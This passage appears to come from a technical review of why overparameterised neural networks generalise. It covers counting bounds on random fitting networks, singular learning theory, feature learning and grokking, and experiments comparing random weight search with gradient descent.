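Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, give a reason for the bias that one can check by counting. Suppose a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output has no bias terms, so it has 100 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 101,000 weights. Suppose also that a network with only 5 hidden neurons computes the correct labels. The large network computes the same function if

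- five of its hidden neurons have the same incoming weights as the small network's neurons (500 weights),
- those five neurons also have the same outgoing weights (5 weights), and
- the other 995 neurons have outgoing weights of zero (995 weights).

This constrains 1,500 weights. The other 99,500 feed into unused neurons and can take any value. If each weight has Q possible values, all equally likely, a randomly drawn network computes the correct function with probability at least Q^(−1,500). The probability of drawing any particular weight setting is Q^(−101,000).

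The sample bound follows by treating guess and check as a search through a list of functions. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the correct function. The search usually ends within about 1/p draws, and the list does not depend on the training data. A function with an error rate of at least ε fits N examples with probability of at most e^(−εN). So a bad function is unlikely to be accepted once e^(−εN) is much smaller than p. Precisely, Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random network that fits the data has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

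N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

With 2-bit weights (Q = 4), ln(1/p) is at most 1,500 × ln 4, or about 2,080. Getting the error below 10% with 95% confidence then takes about 21,000 examples. Counting all 101,000 weights would raise this to 1.4 million, while knowing in advance that five neurons were enough would lower it to about 7,000. With 32-bit weights, the requirement of 21,000 examples rises about sixteenfold.

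The same reasoning shows that, with 50,000 training examples, weight settings with more than 10% error almost certainly make up less than 10^(−200) of the volume that fits the data. If the assumption about the labels holds, this proves the volume hypothesis for this network.

In deeper networks, the copied neurons must also receive no input from the unused neurons in the layer before. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, copying five neurons in each layer constrains about 5,000 of the million weights. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the number of constraints falls to about 2,000 if each neuron has its own scaling factor, as with batch normalisation, because setting that factor to zero switches off an unused neuron.

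### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

The counting argument works only if weights take a limited number of values, because a weight drawn from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero. Buzaglo and colleagues have a continuous version for two-layer networks, but it requires a margin between the data and the target network's boundaries. In their tests on normally distributed inputs, the margin was so small that the continuous version gave no better bound.

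In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the argument to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights. In their construction, the copied weights only have to be close to those of the small network. Each unused neuron has a strongly negative bias and only very weak connections from the copied neurons, so its total input is negative and it outputs exactly zero. Its outgoing weights can therefore take any value in the permitted range.

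Let the small network have width w and depth d, and the large one width W and depth D. Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which a random fitting network differs from the target by more than a set tolerance is at most of the order of

wdWD/n,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output. The construction constrains about wW of the W² weights in each layer, or wWD in total. The extra factor d arises because small changes in the weights can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so a deeper target may need exponentially more precise copying. The cost in the bound is the logarithm of that precision, which grows in proportion to d.

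For a target of width 5 and depth 3 inside a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 150,000. This is far below the network's roughly 9 million weights, but the bound is still informative only with well over 150,000 examples.

The second main result in *Deep lifts* allows an adversary to change m of the n labels by a bounded amount. A random network that fits all the labels, including the changed ones, then has error at most on the order of W(wD + m)d/n. To prove this, Madhow and Wang add to the small network a component that fits each changed label with a narrow spike and leaves the output unchanged on almost all other inputs. They use this component only to show that enough networks fit the labels, and do not claim that a randomly drawn network contains one.

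If m stays fixed as n grows, the effect of the changed labels disappears. If a constant share of labels is wrong, the guarantee is much weaker. In the same example, wrong labels contribute about Wd = 3,000 times their share to the bound, so the bound is vacuous even if only 0.1% of labels are wrong. Mallinar and colleagues found that real networks lose only about one percentage point of accuracy for each extra percentage point of wrong labels. The theorem shows that random fitting networks can tolerate some wrong labels, but it does not explain why real networks tolerate far more than it guarantees.

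### Whether a small network explains the data

All these guarantees require that some small network computes the true labels, or nearly does. No small network fits random labels, so the bounds correctly give no guarantee for them. For real data, the theorems reduce the question of why large networks generalise to the question of why a much smaller network could do the same task.

Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the network that produces the labels would have to be on ImageNet. For their bound to match the error of ResNet-18, a standard image network that gets about 30% of images wrong, the labelling network would need an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet-18 and about 241,000 weights. At 2 bits per weight, it would take up about 60 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues' compressed ImageNet network took up 46 kilobytes and misclassified most of its training images, but the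 labelling network would have to make no mistakes while being only slightly larger.

Such a network may exist even if training cannot find it, so this comparison does not rule it out. Buzaglo and colleagues only need it to exist, whereas a compression bound requires someone to find it. They acknowledge that they cannot check whether it exists, and that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. Their theorem can allow the small network some errors, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Madhow and Wang also cover targets that small networks can only approximate, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp boundary.

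Small width also limits which functions a network can represent. In the example with 100 inputs, the output of a target with five hidden neurons can depend only on five weighted sums of the inputs. This limit matters less for convolutional networks, which start from three colour channels and apply the same filters across the image.

The guarantees also get weaker as the large network grows. They help explain why extra neurons do little harm, but not why extra neurons often reduce test error. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proved that in matrix factorisation, a simpler setting, guess and check generalises worse as width increases but better as depth increases.

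### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a Bayesian form of the same idea. Guess and check discards any weight setting that doesn't fit every example, whereas Bayesian inference keeps every setting w and gives it a probability density proportional to φ(w) · e^(−nL(w)), where φ is the prior distribution, L is the average training loss and n is the number of examples. When n is large, nearly all of the probability in the resulting distribution, called the posterior, lies on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest, so the volume of these settings is what matters.

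In an ordinary statistical model with k parameters, the loss rises in every direction from a single best setting, like a bowl. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a region about √ε wide in each direction, with volume proportional to ε^(k/2). In a neural network, many weight settings compute the same function, so the low-loss region is larger. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the general form of its volume near a given solution as ε shrinks:

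volume ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The learning coefficient λ replaces k/2. The multiplicity m (here not the number of changed labels) makes a smaller, logarithmic correction.

The simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by the product ab of two weights, when the correct output is always 0. The loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form a cross instead of a point. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, a²b² is below 0.0001 in 5.6% of the area, while the loss of an ordinary model, a² + b², is below 0.0001 in only 0.008%. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold shrinks the ordinary region a hundredfold, but the cross-shaped region only about sevenfold. The learning coefficient is ½ for the product and 1 for the ordinary model. The multiplicity is 2 at the centre of the cross and 1 elsewhere on it.

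The main consequence, given in *Math for AI safety* (2026), is that the expected excess loss on new data under Bayesian learning is about λ/n. The product model therefore overfits only as much as an ordinary model with one parameter. The free weights in the counting argument lower λ in the same way. With smooth units in place of ReLUs, the network with 101,000 weights that contains a 5-neuron target has a λ of at most 750, which is half the number of constrained weights, compared with 50,500 for half the total number of weights.

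The theory also predicts sudden changes in which region holds most of the posterior probability as the number of data points, n, grows. A region's posterior probability is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is the region's lowest loss. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.01. The first holds most of the probability until n reaches about 43,000, and the second holds most of it after that. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning as a selection between such regions, which it calls internal models.

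Watanabe proved that the posterior concentrates around the solutions with the smallest λ and, among those, the largest m, and that these solutions minimise the Bayesian generalisation error as n grows. The theorem assumes that some weight setting reproduces the data source exactly and that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks generally lack. It also assumes a fixed network and a growing dataset, so it does not directly cover networks with more weights than examples.

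Calculating λ is hard. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), mathematicians have exact values for deep linear networks and some three-layer networks, but only upper bounds for others. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weight settings near the trained ones.

Exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for large networks, which are trained by SGD instead. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to the stages seen in SGD training is conjectural. *Math for AI safety* also says that the theory does not directly apply to SGD, but notes that SGD can be derived as an approximation to a Bayesian update.

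Larsson has a partial result for gradient descent with very small steps and random noise of equal strength in every direction. Suppose the loss is a⁴b². Every point with a = 0 is a solution with λ = ¼, and every other solution has b = 0 and λ = ½. If training starts at one of these other solutions, the noise keeps pushing b slightly away from zero, and the gradient then reduces the loss partly by shrinking a. His calculation suggests that a drifts towards zero, with a pull that grows as 1/a, and that the weights then stay among the solutions with the smaller λ.

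For general analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, which always goes towards smaller λ or, at equal λ, larger m, but he does not prove that training converges to it. His result does not cover the noise from random batches, whose strength varies with direction. It also describes the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theorem concerns the loss over the whole data source. A network that has memorised random labels has zero training loss too, so a drift towards solutions with small λ on the training set does not by itself imply good predictions.

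## The view that networks generalise by learning features of structured data

On the feature-learning view, training mainly consists of learning to represent inputs in a way that suits the task. The network starts with random internal features and ends with ones that match regularities in the data, so a simple rule built on them also holds for new inputs. Neither the regression theory nor the counting arguments explain how a network learns such features.

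### A rule that depends on three bits

An artificial task called sparse parity shows what fixed features cannot do. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, written as −1 or 1, and the label is the product of three of them, but the learner does not know which three. There are 161,700 possible rules, so about 17 bits of information identify the right one. In principle, 30 examples are enough, because a wrong rule matches each label half the time and the chance that any wrong rule fits all 30 is at most about 1 in 6,600.

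A kernel method needs far more examples. It predicts with Σαᵢ K(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of one function per training example. The labels affect the weights αᵢ, but the functions depend only on the kernel and the inputs. Hsu (2025) derives a lower bound from this in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*. The 161,700 rules are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. The n functions span at most n dimensions, so the squared lengths of the rules' projections onto that space add up to at most n. On average, the method captures at most n/161,700 of a rule's squared length. To guarantee a mean squared error of ε on every rule, it needs at least (1 − ε) × 161,700 examples, or about 145,500 for an error of 0.1. With 1,000 examples the average error is at least 0.994, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

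The bound applies to any kernel chosen without knowledge of the rule, even if the learner chooses the inputs, provided it chooses them all before seeing any labels. Squared error is a harsh measure here, because predictions of size 0.01 with the correct sign would classify perfectly but still have an error of 0.98. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) gives related limits for fixed features under other losses.

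A network that can change its features needs only a few hidden units. Call the relevant bits a, b and c. If each hidden unit cubes its input, four units are enough:

24abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that in every maximum-margin network of this kind, each active unit uses only the relevant bits and gives them weights of equal size. Networks trained by gradient descent with a matching penalty came close to this solution. So on this task, a preference for large margins leads to the right features, although the norm in the theorem differs from the one in Lyu and Li's result.

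### Whether gradient descent finds the features

Parity gives a learner almost no feedback, because a guess with two of the three relevant bits right is no better correlated with the label than a guess with none right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that many kinds of network still learn small versions of the task. They used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant, and drew fresh examples at every step. At the best learning rate, each of fifteen network designs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

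The gradient weakly favours the relevant bits from the start, so training is not the lucky random search it looks like. If it were, some runs would have finished much sooner than usual, but none did in a million. The gradient for the weight on a given bit depends on the average of the label times that bit, over the inputs that switch the hidden unit on. If the bit is relevant, it cancels against itself in the label and leaves a product of two bits. Otherwise the result is a product of four bits, which is usually much less correlated with whether the unit is on. For example, if a unit adds up all 100 bits and switches on when the total exceeds 10, the average is about 0.0024 for a relevant bit and only about 0.00005 in size for an irrelevant one. The relevant weights therefore change about 50 times as fast, long before accuracy improves.

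But reliably detecting an average of 0.0024 takes several hundred thousand examples, which is more than the number of candidate rules, so gradient descent needs far more than the 30 examples that are enough in principle. With n bits, k of them relevant, and a constant level of noise, Barak and colleagues report that gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows at least as n to a power proportional to k. They also prove that the width an ordinary two-layer network needs depends on k and not on n, though the batches must be very large.

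In 2020, Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved a clearer advantage, which *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) summarises. In their version of the task, half of the inputs contain clues to which bits matter. A two-layer network of moderate size then learns the rule by gradient descent with small error, while every kernel method of moderate size and norm still has a substantial loss. The proof does not show that the network's error can be made arbitrarily small. Learned features therefore have a proven advantage when the data contain simple clues to more complicated regularities, but whether photographs contain such clues is an empirical question.

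Fixed features do surprisingly well on CIFAR-10. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and co-authors computed the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and used it to classify images. It reached 77% accuracy, about 6 points less than the corresponding trained network without batch normalisation and similar additions. Zhang and colleagues' perceptrons could learn their features but reached only about 50%. For this dataset, the convolutional architecture seems to matter more than feature learning.

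### Grokking

The strongest evidence that one network can fit the same data with either bad features or good ones is a phenomenon called grokking. In 2022 Alethea Power and co-authors at OpenAI trained small transformers (the type of network used in language models) to fill in arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97. In one run, a network trained on half of the table reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to reach the same level on the other half. Capacity and training error can't explain the improvement, since neither differed much between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

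Neel Nanda and co-authors worked out in 2023 how one such network, a one-layer transformer, added numbers modulo 113. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k. It uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles for a and b, then gives each candidate answer c a score built from cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct sum. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998 of the maximum, so the network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer from its neighbours.

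Nanda's group also measured how far these features had developed at each stage of training. As with parity, the features formed gradually while accuracy on unseen examples was still poor. Accuracy rose suddenly late in training, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and co-authors offered a more general account of grokking as a late move from the lazy regime to feature learning. The network first fits the training set with its initial features and only later changes them. This delays generalisation if the initial features are poorly suited to the task, training starts out lazy, and the dataset is of intermediate size. With too few examples the network never learns the rule, and with many examples test error falls at the same time as training error.

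The long delay in grokking depends on unusual conditions. Weight decay helped greatly in Power's experiments, and Nanda's group saw no grokking without some regularisation, but Kumar's networks grokked without any. Ziming Liu and co-authors produced milder forms of grokking on images, text and molecules by making the initial weights unusually large, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks by keeping the weights small. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) also finds that generative models start learning a rule and memorising examples at different times. Grokking shows that a network can fit its training set exactly without useful features and that further training on the same examples can supply them, but it does not show that ordinary image networks first memorise and then generalise.

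### How much data the features need

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated how many examples a network needs before it can learn the right features. In their model, a teacher network with random weights gives random inputs slightly noisy labels. A student network with the same architecture then learns from those labels as well as Bayesian inference allows. Each input has d numbers, the layer widths are proportional to d, and the number of examples is proportional to d².

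With too few examples, none of the student's hidden units resembles any of the teacher's, and the student learns only the best quadratic approximation to the teacher's function. Above a critical number of examples, the student's hidden units start to align with the teacher's, beginning with those that affect the output most. In one case with d = 200, 100 hidden units and output weights of two sizes, the units with the smaller output weights align only at about 5d² (200,000) examples.

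Counting unknowns shows why. The teacher's function is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. For d = 200, the first three parts have about 200, 20,000 and 1.3 million coefficients. With 200,000 examples, a student can estimate the first two parts directly but not the third. But all the parts depend on the same 20,000 hidden weights, so a student that recovers those weights also gets the cubic and higher parts. A model with fixed random features cannot recover these weights. In a similar experiment, such a model had a higher error than the network despite having about three times as many parameters.

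Deeper teachers are harder to learn because later layers need more data to align than the first hidden layer does.

Training may not find the features even when there is enough data. When all the teacher's output weights were equal, Adam quickly reached a plateau near the error of the quadratic approximation, or near twice that error with ReLU units. The time it took to escape the plateau grew exponentially with d. The tests were inconclusive for output weights drawn from a continuous distribution.

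Making the student wider than the teacher reduced its error but did not lead it to the teacher's features. With 500 hidden units against the teacher's 100, a student trained with Adam reached 1.2 times the error of the quadratic approximation instead of twice, as one would expect from averaging five separate students. This averaging effect is one reason extra width can reduce test error.

The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, though simulations agreed closely with its predictions. A more serious limitation here is that there are ten examples per weight (200,000 examples for 20,000 weights). Barbier and colleagues explain how networks learn features when data are plentiful, but they explain much less about networks with many more weights than examples.

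### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Overparameterised networks often have to memorise some examples and still learn what the others have in common. For example, most English verbs form the past tense by rule, but "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem. A share 1 − ε of the training labels follows a linear rule, and the rest, called facts, are set by coin toss. Facts look the same as label noise to the learner, but here the model must reproduce them as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

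A linear model cannot do both well, whereas kernel regression can. The kernels they study depend on the similarity ρ of two inputs, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones in high dimensions. Only two properties of the kernel matter: its slope at zero, A = K′(0), and the remainder, B = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0). The linear part, A, learns the rule. The remainder has almost no effect unless an input is compared with itself, so it gives each training example something like a private memory slot. With squared loss, the best balance is

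B/A = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

or about 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are facts. If B is smaller, the model needs a ridge penalty to learn the rule as well as it can, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. If B is larger, it remembers every fact but learns the rule less well. At the best ratio, an exact fit recalls every fact and misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs when there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension. No method of any kind could get below 20.1%.

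Quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves the error of the kernel, whose features are fixed, but quarters the lowest possible error. It is an open problem whether a network that learns its features could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tested learned features on CIFAR-10. Networks were trained to tell cats from dogs, but 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels. After training each network, they froze its features and refitted only the last layer with different ridge penalties. With random features, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs left the model unable to reproduce the labels of many cars. With the features of a trained four-layer convolutional network, accuracy was much better, and the model with the best penalty still reproduced every car's label. Mislabelled cats would be a harder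 test, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs and the network can represent them separately. The experiment also doesn't explain how training produces such features.

Unlike the random labels in this model, real exceptions can help predict new examples. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorising rare cases may be necessary for low test error. Suppose a tenth of all images belong to rare kinds, each of which makes up one image in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000, about 37% of those kinds will appear exactly once. A learner cannot tell such a single example from a labelling mistake, and if it ignores them all, it loses its only examples of the kinds that make up 3.7% of new images. Fitting them all does little harm if few labels are wrong.

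The argument assumes that the data contain many rare kinds of example and that the network learns features. Memorising a photograph of an unusual breed of dog helps the network classify another photograph of that breed only if it represents the two as similar.

### What counts as structure

The claim that networks generalise because data are structured needs a definition of "structured" that can be checked without training a network. If "structured" just means that networks generalise on the data, the explanation is circular.

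For artificial tasks, structure can be defined by, for example, the number of relevant bits. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) points to a more general measure, the information exponent, which is roughly the smallest number of input variables whose combination correlates with the label. For the parity of three bits, it is 3. For a majority vote among the same three bits, it is 1, because each relevant bit matches the label 75% of the time. Both rules depend on three bits out of 100, but the exponent correctly predicts that the majority is easy to learn by gradient descent and the parity is hard.

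For images, Batterman and Woodward propose several properties: brightness changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edges, groups of more than two pixels are correlated, and the statistics look much the same at every resolution. Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek measured the last of these in the 1990s in photographs of trees, rocks and a stream, and found that the strength of contrast at spatial frequency k falls off roughly as 1/k². They did not use a neural network, so the measurement is not circular.

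The implicit-bias view also needs these properties to explain generalisation, because a preference for functions with small norm does not by itself lead to good predictions. Batterman and Woodward suggest that this preference works on photographs because photographs are mostly smooth. One of their referees objected that any such property of the data could be restated as a restriction on the functions the network effectively uses. Perhaps it could, but the restriction would still help only with data that fit it.

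The random-label experiment showed, however, that the definition also has to cover how the labels relate to the images. Batterman and Woodward argue that correlations among many pixels also distinguish one class from another, and they accept that the relevant patterns may not be ones a person would recognise.

A better test is to destroy one kind of structure and predict which networks will do worse. Lotfi and colleagues shuffled pixels, which worsened only the convolutional network's performance. This is good evidence of this kind, but it covers only one regularity and one architecture. None of these definitions yet gives a number, computable from a set of labelled photographs, that predicts how well a given network will do on new ones.

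## Whether gradient descent is needed

The optimiser view and the volume view can be tested by guess and check, which draws networks at random and keeps those that fit the training set. On the optimiser view, most weight settings that fit the training set generalise badly and gradient descent finds the exceptions, so the kept networks should do much worse on new data than trained ones, perhaps no better than chance. On the volume view, nearly all of these settings generalise, so the kept networks should do about as well as trained ones. The comparison can also show whether the benefit of extra width comes from the optimiser, because if it does, it should disappear under random search.

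### Random search on a few images

Some networks fit their training data but generalise badly. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found examples by training small networks on 11 examples with a "poisoned" loss, which pushed the networks to fail on five test examples. Their main experiments used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. Chiang and colleagues report in slides for a talk that LeNet can fit its whole training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

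They then ran guess and check on training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The resulting networks did much better on test images than linear models, and Chiang and colleagues judged their accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Accuracy also rose with width, which they took as a sign that good solutions fill a larger share of the weight space in larger networks.

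But they only compared networks with similar training losses. Since scaling up the weights of a network that fits the training data lowers its loss without changing its predictions, they rescaled every layer to a fixed length, recomputed the loss and grouped the networks by the result. Within a group, SGD and guess and check had similar test accuracy. They acknowledge in the slides that SGD would do much better without the grouping, because most randomly drawn networks have higher losses. This is a serious concession, because the volume hypothesis concerns all fitting networks, in proportion to how often random draws produce them. The rescaled loss is low when the output margins are large relative to the size of the weights, so the grouping holds fixed something that gradient descent may improve.

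Guess and check is too slow for larger training sets, so they used methods such as Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time. Accuracy was again similar to that of SGD, though they say that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had argued that the shape of the loss must matter more than the choice of optimiser, because networks trained with many different optimisers generalise far better than a linear model. However, methods that lower the loss step by step may share a bias that uniform sampling lacks. These results therefore suggest that training doesn't need gradients, but they don't show whether it needs to lower the loss gradually.

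The architecture clearly contributes to generalisation. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the guess-and-check result still holds with squared loss instead of cross-entropy, but not with an "unbiased learner", an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

### Giving gradient descent a proper start

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that Chiang's group had used starting weights that lowered SGD's accuracy. They used SGD to train 2,000 LeNets on 16 MNIST images, eight 0s and eight 7s, and used guess and check to find another 2,000 that fitted the same images. When every weight started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the 2,008 test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy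 of guess and check did not change, because it does not depend on the scale of the weights.

The standard method, Kaiming initialisation, gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. In the largest layer of the full-size LeNet, each unit has 256 inputs, and the usual form of the rule gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.58 for weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These differences multiply over the network's five layers, so the uniform weights make the output scores roughly a thousand times larger. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the output margins grow, so training stops almost as soon as a network with such large scores fits the data.

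In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 networks that they had found by guess and check. These networks already classified all 16 training images correctly and averaged 82.5% accuracy on the test set. SGD raised the average to 95%. The improvement cannot come from getting more training images right, so SGD must have moved from typical solutions that fit the training images to better ones.

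These results partly support both views. A function picked at random from all those that fit the 16 images would score about 50%, while a typical network that fits them does far better, so the architecture accounts for most of the rise above chance. SGD then removes nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors, so the strong claim that it hardly matters which fitting solution training reaches is false in this experiment.

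### Extra width and extra depth

For the MNIST tests, Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet so that it had between 269 and 43,746 weights. Even the smallest version could fit any labels on up to 32 images. When trained by SGD, wider LeNets had higher test accuracy, as did wider versions of a perceptron and a small residual network, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With guess and check, accuracy stayed about the same at every width, apart from a slight rise among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random draw fitted the data also hardly changed with width. The pattern was the same with 128 MNIST images.

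Chiang's group had found that width helps random search too. Peleg and Hein attribute the disagreement to how the earlier experiment rescaled the loss. It divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, each the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. This norm equals the spectral norm if a layer stretches only one direction, but is ten times as large if the layer stretches 100 directions equally. The same rescaled loss can therefore correspond to different input margins in narrow and wide networks. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input changes. Among networks with similar losses on this scale, the accuracy of guess and check fell with width. The average accuracy over all fitting networks, which doesn't depend on how the loss is scaled, stayed flat as width increased.

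Width therefore seems to help through its effect on SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. The narrowest network also generalised well when SGD trained it on 400 images, so good weight settings exist for it, but SGD does not find them from a few images. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find them. If so, today's large networks would partly make up for a limitation of SGD.

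Extra depth had a different effect. Going from two layers (198 weights) to five (4,753 weights) lowered the accuracy of guess and check, while SGD's accuracy fell or stayed level. Because the two trends were similar, Peleg and Hein attribute them to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful. They also found that deeper random networks fit the training set less often, and take this as evidence that such networks compute more complex functions. But they note elsewhere that random networks tend to give every input the same label, which would also make a fit less likely.

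### Where width provably hurts random search

For matrix factorisation, Alexander and colleagues proved that the accuracy of guess and check on the unknown part of a table falls to chance as the matrices get wider. Its accuracy becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows, at least for a linear model with normalised Gaussian weights. Gradient descent does well in both cases.

A small table shows why width hurts guess and check. Suppose the first row is (2, 4), the second row starts with 3, and the last entry is missing. If the table is a product of a single column and a single row, every exact fit gives 3 × 4/2 = 6. With an inner width of 1,000, each entry is a sum of 1,000 random products. These sums behave almost like independent normal variables, so the three known entries give almost no information about the fourth. Guess and check draws random weights until the known entries match,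 so it fills the gap with a random number. Gradient descent that starts near zero avoids this because it tends towards low-rank solutions, which leave most of the extra width unused.

Depth helps because a long product of random matrices stretches one direction far more than any other. For two-by-two matrices with independent standard normal entries, the ratio of the larger stretch to the smaller typically doubles with each extra matrix, so after 20 matrices it is about a million. After normalisation, almost every draw is close to a table of rank one. If the true table also has rank one, a draw that matches enough known entries must be nearly right everywhere. The bias towards rank one would be a disadvantage if the true table had rank two.

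These results seem to conflict with those of Peleg and Hein, who found that random search was harmed by depth but not by width. The effect of width probably differs because the data differ. A very wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process, which gives similar outputs to similar inputs, so fitting one picture of a 7 affects the prediction for another. The entries of a table have no such similarity for a wide linear product to use. The distribution of functions also changes less and less as a network gets wider, which would explain why the accuracy of guess and check on images levelled off. Depth helps random search only if the functions that deep random networks tend to compute suit the task.

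### Small batches and bad starting points

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) combines descent with the noise of small random batches, and some theorists have credited the noise with selecting good solutions. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) tested this by computing every gradient on the whole training set. With random data augmentation, a standard residual network, ResNet-18, reached 95.67% on CIFAR-10, as good as a highly tuned SGD baseline. Augmentation also adds randomness, so the paper reports runs with no randomness during training as well. The table compares these runs with SGD, and its expanded set contains ten fixed versions of each image.

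| Training images | Method | Steps | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD, standard settings | 117,000 | 84.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD, tuned settings | 117,000 | 90.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full batch, clipping and regulariser | 3,000 | 89.17 |
| Tenfold expansion | SGD | 117,000 | 95.20 |
| Tenfold expansion | Full batch, longer training only | 3,000 | 88.44 |
| Tenfold expansion | Full batch, clipping and regulariser | 3,000 | 95.11 |

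Clipping limits the length of each gradient step. On the expanded set, full-batch training without clipping or the regulariser was almost 7 points worse than SGD. Batch noise is not necessary, but it may have a useful effect that full-batch training has to get in another way. These results don't support guess and check, since full-batch training still moves downhill from its starting point.

Gradient descent does not guarantee a good solution either. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes how to construct starting points from which SGD fits the training data but generalises badly. One first trains the network on the training images with random labels, without using their true labels. When the network is then trained on the true labels, it fits them but keeps some of the complexity it needed to memorise the random ones. With the usual explicit regularisers, the bad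 starting point did not harm final generalisation.

This need not conflict with Peleg and Hein's result that SGD improved nearly all of the networks it started from, even though they already fitted the data. Those networks were drawn at random, and random draws almost never produce a network like one trained to memorise. SGD seems to do well from typical starting points but can fail from specially chosen ones, so its good results depend partly on where training starts. The usual starting point is itself a random draw from the distribution that the volume view studies.

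### What would settle the question

Randomly sampling weights until they fit a training set of realistic size would test the volume hypothesis directly, but it would take far too many draws. The chance that a random network fits n examples is a product of n accuracies, each being the share of networks fitting the earlier examples that also classify the next one correctly. Even if every accuracy were 99%, fitting 50,000 examples would take about 10^218 draws. Methods that move through the weight space in small steps can fit more examples than random sampling can, but it is hard to check that they visit each region in proportion to its volume.

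Small experiments don't show whether the advantage of gradient descent persists as datasets grow. If it keeps shrinking, as it usually did in Pakman and colleagues' comparison, the volume hypothesis could be nearly right for large datasets but wrong for the tiny ones on which guess and check is possible. Even a small difference in accuracy can matter, though, since going from 99% to 100% removes all the remaining errors.

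A theorem covering nonlinear networks of any width and depth could also settle the matter. Madhow and Wang partly achieved this in 2026 with an upper bound on the error of random ReLU networks, a learner that they say "cannot be feasibly implemented". The bound grows with both width and depth, but the error itself may not. Deciding between the two views would also require a lower bound on the error of guess and check, and an upper bound on the error of gradient descent for the same task.

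Generalisation is hard to prove for either guess and check or gradient descent. For guess and check, one has to know which functions nonlinear networks compute when their weights are drawn at random and only those that fit the training data are kept. Theorists can describe these functions mainly in extreme cases such as infinite width. Even for products of matrices, the answer changes when width and depth grow together. With matrices 100 wide, each extra matrix increases the ratio of the two largest singular values by only about 0.5%, so it takes about 900 matrices, rather than about seven, to reach a ratio of 100. For gradient descent, the implicit-bias theorems for deep networks describe the solutions it approaches, but not their test error.

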